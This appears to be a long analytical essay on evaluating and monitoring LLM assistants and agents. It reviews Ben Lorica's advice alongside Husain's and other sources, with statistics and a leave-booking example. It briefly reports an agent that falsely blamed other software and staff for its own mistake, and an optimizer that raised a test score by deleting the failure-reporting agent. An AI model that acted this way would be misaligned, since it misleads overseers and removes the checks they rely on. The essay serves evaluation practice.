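A company with no such record can have a language model write the questions. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes how to vary them. The team lists the product's features, the situations it will face and its types of user, then asks the model for a question for each combination. Three leave topics, three situations (the policy gives the answer, the policy doesn't cover the question, two policies apply) and three kinds of worker make 27 questions. Husain uses the model only for the questions, because any expected answers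 it wrote would carry over its mistakes. Someone also has to check that each question creates the intended situation. If the policies answer a question meant to be unanswerable, the test will mark a correct answer wrong.

Twenty typical questions would probably include very few whose answers aren't in the policies. Husain and Shreya Shankar's guide on hamel.dev recommends roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions to test whether a model declines when it should. With that mix, an assistant that always declines or never declines fails about half the test.

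Lorica recommends a scoring pyramid with cheap code checks at the base, an LLM-as-judge in the middle and human experts at the top. Code can confirm that an answer cites an existing passage and that "five" and "March 31" appear where they should. The LLM can then check whether the cited passage supports every claim, and an HR specialist can review any cases still in doubt.

Lorica says this arrangement lowers costs because cheap checks remove obvious failures before the expensive checks run. The saving can't exceed the share of answers that fail the cheap checks. If 5% of the assistant's answers lack a valid citation, the team saves 5% of its judging costs. A better reason to write code checks is that they apply a clear rule exactly and return the same result every time.

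Setting up the judge takes more work than the guide suggests. For each type of failure a judge is meant to catch, hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 examples labelled by a trusted expert, with enough passes and failures to measure the judge's mistakes in both directions. At two minutes an answer, 150 labels take five hours. The labels matter because models can be biased when they judge their own outputs, as Husain and Shankar acknowledge. They say that using the same model as assistant and judge is usually fine for a narrow pass-or-fail question, but they still want the team to check the judge against human labels.

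Lorica also suggests saving money by running the three most expensive tests on 10% of the cases. This doesn't fit his advice on dataset size, because 10% of a 20-question set is two questions. It makes sense with 500 questions, where an expert would read 50 answers instead of 500. If five of those 50 were bad, the true share of bad answers would probably be between about 4% and 21%. That range is narrow enough to detect a serious problem but too wide to confirm a small improvement.

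He also wants teams to connect test scores to results that executives care about, such as hours saved or support tickets avoided. Suppose staff ask the assistant 200 questions a month, and a change raises its accuracy from 82% to 92%. That prevents 20 wrong answers, and if HR spends 45 minutes fixing the effects of each one, the change saves 15 hours a month. The team can compare that with the cost of the work. Customer satisfaction, another measure Lorica mentions, is riskier here because an employee wrongly told that ten days carry over will be happier than one correctly told five, at least until the error surfaces in April.

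Finally, he recommends writing a short document for each test set, stating its purpose, data sources, success measures and update schedule, partly because auditors increasingly ask for evidence of quality checks. For the policy assistant, the document should also record which version of the policy each expected answer came from. If the company cuts the allowance to three days and nobody updates the test, the test will mark the correct answer as wrong.

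The guide follows each piece of advice with a line headed "Business Impact". According to one, organisations with systematic evaluation report fewer production incidents and develop faster. According to another, layered checks improve accuracy while cutting costs. Gradient Flow cites no study, survey or company for any of these claims. Some are plausible, but careful organisations may have fewer incidents for reasons other than evaluation, and a manager shouldn't present the claims as findings in a budget request.

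### What twenty questions can show

If the assistant answers 18 of the 20 questions correctly, it scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The result is compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

Such a small set can't rank models that are close in accuracy. On 20 questions, a model that is right 80% of the time will tie with or beat one that is right 90% of the time in about a quarter of tests, if their errors are independent. Telling 90% from 85% reliably takes nearly 700 questions for each model. Using the same questions for both helps, because the team can then ignore the ones on which the models agree. Even then, the smallest result that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level is six disagreements with the same model right every time.

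A small set is much better at catching large failures. The table gives the chance that at least one test question exposes a fault, assuming that the team picks its test questions at random from users' questions and that the fault appears every time a question triggers it.

| Share of questions that trigger the fault | 10 test questions | 20 test questions | 100 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
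| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |

If a new prompt makes the assistant drop deadlines from a third of its answers, 20 questions will almost certainly reveal the fault. But if the prompt confuses only contractors, who ask one question in a hundred, the team will probably miss the fault unless it deliberately adds a contractor's question.

Lorica calls his 10 to 20 examples a first regression test, meaning a check that a change hasn't broken what used to work, and they are enough for that. In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that teams put off automated tests because they imagine having to prepare 100 or 1,000 examples, and he suggests starting with about five and improving from there. He considers a test to be in error if a skilled human judge finds system A significantly better than system B and the test scores don't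 reflect that. By that rule, a 20-question set will often be in error once a team uses it to choose between two good models. A mature set has 100 or more examples, according to hamel.dev, depending on how many workflows and known failures it has to cover.

### Starting from failures

Husain, a consultant who has been a guest on Lorica's podcast, would have the team read what the system does before writing tests. Someone who knows the subject reads real conversations, notes what went wrong, groups the notes by type of failure and counts them. The team fixes the simple faults straight away and writes tests for the ones that persist. The suggested pool on hamel.dev is about 100 varied traces. A person should read at least the first 30 unaided, because early suggestions from a model can bias the reader.

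Husain's main example is Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry. Its team annotated dozens of conversations and found that three types of problem made up over 60% of the failures. One type involved dates, and the assistant failed 66% of the time when a customer said something like "two weeks from now". The team wrote tests for that fault and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. No public ranking was likely to point to it, and GDPx leaves out real estate. The figures come from Husain, a consultant who also sells a course on the method, and he doesn't give the number of test cases or say how much the product improved overall. But a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance, unless the team used only a handful of cases.

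Husain calls generic metrics, such as ready-made scores for helpfulness, "worse than useless". Some clients celebrated a 10% rise in a helpfulness score while their users still struggled with basic tasks. The guide on hamel.dev is a little milder and allows experienced teams to use such scores to find conversations worth reading, but never to measure quality.

This conflicts with Lorica's suggestion, in his post on hallucination, that teams test models with a benchmark such as HaluEval. HaluEval mostly tests whether a model can recognise hallucinated answers in prepared examples. A model could be good at that and still invent a manager's approval when answering a question about leave. The custom test that Lorica offered as an alternative suits the policy assistant better.

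Lorica and Husain agree in most other respects. In his April 2025 post, Lorica told teams to examine real usage logs, sort the problems into categories and fix them in order of frequency and impact, which is Husain's method in brief. Both prefer real cases and want teams to use code for every check it can perform.

Lorica and Husain differ more on who should set the standard, and when. In Lorica's guide, an engineer writes the expected outputs on the first day. Husain would leave that to a subject expert, and warns that people discover what they want from a system only as they read its answers. An engineer might accept "Five days" as a complete answer, while an HR specialist who has read thirty conversations would know that employees keep missing the March deadline and require the answer to mention it. Husain's approach seems better for a product whose answers depend on expert knowledge.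 Lorica's is quicker and works well when the right output is obvious in advance, as with a required format.

A company could compare two ways of building a test set on its own product. One person would spend a day writing 20 expected answers, and another would spend a day reading traces and writing tests for the failures in them. A few months after release, the company would take a random sample of real failures and count how many each test set would have caught. The team could also check whether HaluEval ranks models the way its own questions do by running eight models on both and comparing the rankings. With eight models, the rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

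## Reliability after release: consistency, monitoring and human review

In his July 2025 evaluation guide, Lorica wrote that a system that gives good-enough results 99.9% of the time is more valuable than one that gives brilliant results 80% of the time. Gradient Flow compares this priority to that of database engineers, who put consistency and availability ahead of peak speed.

The preference makes sense when failures waste a lot of time. Suppose a good-enough answer saves an employee five minutes and a brilliant one saves ten. If each failure wastes 15 minutes, both systems save about five minutes per question. If each failure wastes 45 minutes, the brilliant system loses a minute per question on average, while the dependable one still saves nearly five. But if users can immediately spot and ignore bad answers, the brilliant system saves eight minutes per question and the dependable one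 saves five.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### What a hundred runs can show

Lorica's guide suggests running the most important user journey 100 times and measuring how much the outputs vary. Any scenario with less than 95% consistency "needs immediate attention". A hundred runs are enough to find a badly unstable system, but not to show that a system meets Lorica's ideal of 99.9% reliability. A system that fails 3% of the time, 30 times as often as that ideal allows, would still pass the 95% threshold in about 92% of such tests.

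With 95% confidence, 100 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing 99% reliability takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. At two minutes an answer, a person would need 100 hours to read 3,000 answers. A model could score them instead, but if it wrongly flagged 5% of good answers, it would report about 150 failures even if all 3,000 answers were good. In practice, a team can show 99.9% reliability only for things that code can check exactly, such as whether a booking stays within the employee's leave balance.

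Consistent answers can also be consistently wrong, for example when the policy document is out of date.

Repeating one question also doesn't test other wordings of it. In January 2026, Gradient Flow's *Your AI passed benchmarks. Why is it failing in production?* described a Harvard test in which a medical AI recommended growth hormone for a patient when told to act as a physician, but refused it for the same patient when told to act as an insurance representative. Lorica calls this non-deterministic, but the instructions had changed, and the system might have given the same answer every time under either role. Running ten wordings ten times each would reveal more than running one wording 100 times.

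### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser's team at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

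They score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The score measures consistency separately from accuracy, so a team needs both numbers.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models predicted their own success more accurately and broke fewer rules, but their results were hardly more consistent from run to run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This supports Lorica's view that a more capable model isn't automatically more reliable. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, so the trade-off he saw between reasoning and factual accuracy doesn't extend to reliability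 in general.

The study has limits. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the leading models of late 2026, and 26 tasks is a small set. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold (the software around the model) per benchmark, so their results can't show whether the model or its environment matters more.

An average can also hide tasks that an agent does dependably. In a banking test described in *A Data-Driven Explanation*, GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of tasks on one attempt and 13.4% on all four attempts. If it had had the same 25.5% chance of passing every task, it would have passed only about 0.4% of them all four times. The agent was evidently reliable on some tasks and poor on others, so a bank could release it for only the tasks it handles reliably, provided the bank can tell in advance which requests those are.

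### Following a run from trace to test

Lorica gives his most detailed advice on monitoring live systems in *Beyond Black Boxes*, sent to Gradient Flow newsletter readers on December 9, 2025. He wants teams to plan for observability from the first design document and to treat the trace as its basic unit. The trace should record what the agent planned, which tools it called and what those tools returned, as well as the usual timestamps and status codes.

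Harrison Chase of LangChain, which sells tools for building and tracing agents, explains the need in Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*. When an application calls a model once, the application's code determines the input, so an engineer already knows what it is. In an agent, the model's input at step eight depends on what happened in the first seven steps.

Asking an agent what went wrong is an unreliable way to find out. SaaStr, which runs conferences for software companies, found that an agent had left one of the most popular sessions off an agenda. The agent's first answer blamed another company's software, and its next suggested that the staff had asked for a filter. Both explanations were false. When questioned further, the agent replied that it had no clear record of which change had removed the session.

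Lorica's July guide already covered offline and online evaluation. He then adds real-time failure detection, which looks for suspicious runs while they are happening so that someone can step in. This matters most for agents that take actions, because a wrong payment may need to be caught sooner than a wrong answer.

Lorica recommends dividing the agent into stages to make faults easier to locate, such as reading the request, searching, planning, calling tools and writing the reply. Between stages, engineers place hooks, which are points where they can attach code to save a trace, run a check or send the case to a person. When a new kind of failure appears, they can change a hook without rewriting the agent.

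Some actions never appear in the agent's own trace. If the agent starts a script, the trace may record only that the script ran. Lorica points to AgentSight, a research prototype that uses eBPF to record, at the operating-system level, the processes, files and network connections involved.

Suppose the policy assistant can now file leave requests. On Sunday, March 15, 2026, an employee writes, "Book next week off, using my carried-over days." She means the week that starts the next morning. The assistant books March 23 to 27 and replies, "Your leave request is in." On Monday her manager asks where she is, and she complains to HR.

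An engineer opens the trace for that conversation. The search found the right rule, and the leave system confirmed the employee had five days left. The planning stage then sent "next week" to a date tool that starts its weeks on Sunday. The tool treated March 15 as the first day of the current week and returned the dates for the week after. The booking went through, and the reply left out the dates, so the employee couldn't spot the mistake. Every tool had reported success, so the mistake wouldn't have appeared in a log of status codes.

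The engineer makes the date tool start its weeks on Monday and has the agent show the dates and wait for approval before it files. The new test uses the same message and leave balance, with the clock set to that Sunday. Without the fixed clock, the old version would pass the test six days out of seven. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) makes the general point that engineers can turn a live failure into a test if they can save the agent's environment and replay the run in it.

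Lorica's July guide recommends building such tests continually. Each week, the team reads the worst 5% of interactions and adds the five most instructive failures to its test set. Chang, Shen and colleagues object to relying mainly on such repairs in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, because a team that patches one reported error at a time fails to anticipate related ones. *The HGD Algorithm* adds that an early choice in a conversation changes everything after it, so a saved example may not resemble what the agent encounters next time.

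Both objections are reasonable, and the engineer can partly answer them by testing other days, month-ends and phrases such as "the coming week". Lorica had described a more automatic method in March 2025, in Gradient Flow's *From Prototype Purgatory to Production-Grade AI Agents*. The article says many agents do well in controlled tests but struggle with real users, partly because small, hand-made test sets miss long conversations and unusual combinations of rules. It recommends IntellAgent, an open-source tool that represents an agent's rules as a graph, uses the graph to generate scenarios, and simulates whole conversations in which the subject changes. The tool then reports which rule the agent broke.

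The post says that early use "is already demonstrating" IntellAgent's potential but gives no failure rates from before or after that use. Simulated users also behave as their designers expect. Google sells a similar simulator, but its *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* says artificial scenarios are a way to get started and can't replace real traffic.

### When a right answer counts as a failure

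Lorica's July guide says an agent's correct answer reached by an inefficient or risky path "still represents a system failure". Suppose an agent books the right week of leave but checks the employee's balance by opening a file of everyone's leave records, including sick leave. Nothing goes wrong this time. But if the agent copies someone else's details into a reply once in every 500 such runs, a 100-run test will miss the problem 82% of the time, while 10,000 runs will produce about 20 leaks.

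*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also recommends measuring the whole run, because an agent's reliability depends on how it acts throughout a task. The survey notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser's group leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because of such rare catastrophic failures. An average could make an agent look excellent even if it caused a catastrophe in 1% of its runs.

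In May 2026, however, Lorica's Gradient Flow praised Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for checking only whether the agent reached the required result. The advantage is that an agent may find a good route that the test's designers didn't think of. Lorica's December guide suggests measuring how often an agent follows a near-ideal "golden path", which could penalise such a route. The Princeton results suggest that it often would, because agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order.

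A team can avoid the conflict by checking the result and listing forbidden actions, without prescribing the order of steps. For the leave agent, the list would include reading other people's records and booking without a manager's approval. Inefficiency belongs in a separate measure, because an agent that takes twelve steps instead of six has wasted some money but still booked the right week off for the employee.

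### Sorting the alerts

Nobody can read every trace from a busy system, so Lorica suggests using code and model judges to pick out suspicious runs for people to examine. If an agent completes 10,000 runs and 2% fail, a judge that catches 90% of the 200 failures raises 180 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 good runs, it raises 490 false alerts. About 27% of the 670 alerts are then real, and reading all of them at two minutes each takes about 22 hours.

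| Failures caught | Good runs wrongly flagged | Alerts | Real failures among them | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 670 | 180 | 20 |
| 99% | 5% | 688 | 198 | 2 |
| 90% | 1% | 278 | 180 | 20 |

Cutting false flags from 5% to 1% saves reviewers 13 hours. Raising the catch rate saves them no time, but it could still be the more valuable improvement, depending on how much damage the 20 missed failures would do.

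The number of alerts is also a bad estimate of the failure rate. The judge flags 6.7% of runs, over three times the true rate. A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

This gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 2%. If the false-flag rate were 6% instead, the same 670 alerts would imply a failure rate of only 0.8%. The team therefore needs many expert-labelled good runs to measure the false-flag rate accurately.

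Google advises teams to trust changes in a judge's scores more than any single score. A change shows whether the agent got better or worse, but not by how much. If the true failure rate halves to 1%, alerts fall by only 13%, from 670 to 585.

Lorica wants teams to treat the evaluator, too, as a product that needs maintenance. He recommends tracking its false alarms and misses, and reviewing the last five live problems it failed to catch. MLflow, a toolkit for developing AI systems, can adjust a judge using experts' scores. Misses are harder to find than false alarms, which reviewers see anyway. In the example, the 9,330 unflagged runs contain 20 failures, and a random sample of 100 has only about a 19% chance of including at least one. Lorica's five-problem review relies largely on complaints, which reveal only the misses that someone noticed.

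For human review, his July guide proposes a weekly half-hour meeting in which an engineer, a product manager and a subject expert discuss ten doubtful or low-scoring outputs. That is enough time to refine the judging criteria but not to monitor a large system. Reading the worst 5% of 10,000 weekly runs, as the same guide suggests, would take about 17 hours. Reviewers also have to agree with one another, and Microsoft recommends training them on shared examples and measuring how often they do.

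By January 2026, Lorica was more worried about the reviewers. He cited a mammography trial in which radiologists with AI assistance found 50% of cancers, compared with 68% for unaided colleagues, because they took the absence of an alert to mean a clean scan. He wrote that the aided radiologists caught only half as many cancers as their colleagues, but his figures work out to about three-quarters as many. He also described gastroenterologists who, after regularly using an AI tool, became worse at finding polyps without it. Reviewers who learn that 73% of alerts are false may also start dismissing them too quickly. A team can check for this by adding known failures to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

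### Cost, privacy and errors users can't see

Monitoring costs money even before anyone reviews an alert. If each trace is 20,000 tokens long and an LLM judge costs $1 per million tokens, scoring 10,000 runs costs $200. Scoring a random 10% costs $20 and still gives a usable estimate of the failure rate, but it can't stop failures in the other 9,000 runs. Teams that need to prevent harm have to run a cheap check on every risky action, but can use the more expensive judge on only a sample of runs.

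Rare faults are hard to detect quickly through monitoring when a product is small. If employees ask 200 questions a month, a fault that affects one question in 1,000 will appear about once every five months, so the team depends more on tests before release.

In his July guide, Lorica tells teams to log all production interactions, but neither that guide nor the one on observability discusses who may read the logs or how long to keep them. This is a serious omission for an HR assistant, since employees will ask it about illness, pregnancy and disputes with managers. Full traces also copy whatever the agent looked up. The company could restrict access, delete raw traces after a month and use invented employees in its permanent tests. Removing personal details immediately is safer but can remove evidence, such as the message date that was the clue in the failed booking.

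The observability guide also recommends that teams use product analytics and user feedback as their main quality signal, and link ratings, complaints and business results to individual traces. Such a link is valuable because it let the engineer go straight to the failed booking. However, feedback is a weak measure of quality. If 200 of 10,000 runs fail, users can recognise half of those failures, and one in 20 of those users complains, the team receives five reports. ACM Queue reports that Microsoft's Azure team checked new models with LLM judges and employees' thumbs-up ratings, a method that eliminates outrageous output but does not clearly distinguish degrees of quality.

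Lorica's April 2026 Gradient Flow post, *Stop tweaking your AI models. Do this instead*, calls "silent state corruption" the most dangerous trap. In this failure, an agent produces plausible outputs whose errors, such as small mistakes in medication doses, build up unnoticed. Users can't report these errors. Their complaints help reveal visible problems, but a team needs experts to read a random sample of traces to find the rest.

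### What changed in 2026

Lorica's 2026 posts focus more on preventing failures. Gradient Flow's *Agent Optimization*, from January, still starts with traces, which it compares to a flight recorder, and recommends sorting failures by cause so that teams can fix the most common causes first. But it also covers software that automatically rewrites an agent's prompts and structure to raise its test score. One such program improved the score by deleting the agent that reported failures. Lorica recommends letting the program change only specified parts of the system, so that it can't remove the checks.

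In April he went further and told teams to treat the model as a fixed engine and improve everything around it. He wrote that an expert who insists on reviewing every output becomes "a ceiling" on what the system can achieve, so preset conditions should decide which cases go to a person. This revises his earlier emphasis on regular review and is hard to reconcile with an example from his January post, in which clinicians had to read every message from a therapy chatbot to catch false medical advice. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* gives the later view some support for code. It describes a workflow with heavy testing and no review that produced much better software than any review-based workflow its author had seen. But code can be run through thousands of automatic tests overnight, and no comparable check exists for advice to a patient.

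Lorica's main evidence for leaving the model alone is that LangChain moved a coding agent from 30th to 5th place on a benchmark by changing only the system around the model. This shows that the surrounding system can matter a great deal, but a change in rank doesn't show how many more tasks the agent completed. He repeated the advice in a May 19 post whose title began "Stop upgrading your LLM".

This is too strong as a general rule. In the Princeton study, newer models had better-calibrated confidence and broke fewer rules, two useful improvements. Suppliers also retire old models, so no team can keep the same one forever. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that prompts, tools and workflows tuned for one model often stop helping, or do harm, with a newer one. A team should therefore rerun its tests at each upgrade and try the new model with some of the old workarounds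 removed.

Lorica has also become warier of elaborate designs. In January he was enthusiastic about programs that search for better arrangements of agents and cited accuracy gains of 50% or more from redesigning a workflow and adding memory. By March, Gradient Flow's *Why smarter agent architecture does not always improve results* warned that teams easily mistake complexity for progress, and that simple tools with rigorous evaluation often do better. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) had similarly found that, on a coding test, calling a model several times could beat complex agents at much lower cost.

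The first rule in Gradient Flow's *Nine Practical Rules for Agents Doing Real Work*, published in August, is prevention, which means putting hard constraints in software rather than in prompts. A prompt that tells the leave agent never to exceed the balance will usually work, but a leave system that rejects requests over the balance will work every time. The rule wouldn't have prevented the failed booking, though. Software can enforce limits that someone has written down, but March 23 to 27 was a valid week, and only the employee knew which week she meant.

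The same limit applies to the mathematical proofs that Lorica discussed in the autumn. A proof covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested, but it shows only that the program meets its specification. If the specification for Stoica's database had not required it to keep data, the version that stored nothing could have passed a proof as well. In a later Gradient Flow post, "Building AI Agents Is Getting Easier. Running Them Isn't," Lorica examines whether his nine rules hold for agents in banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers.
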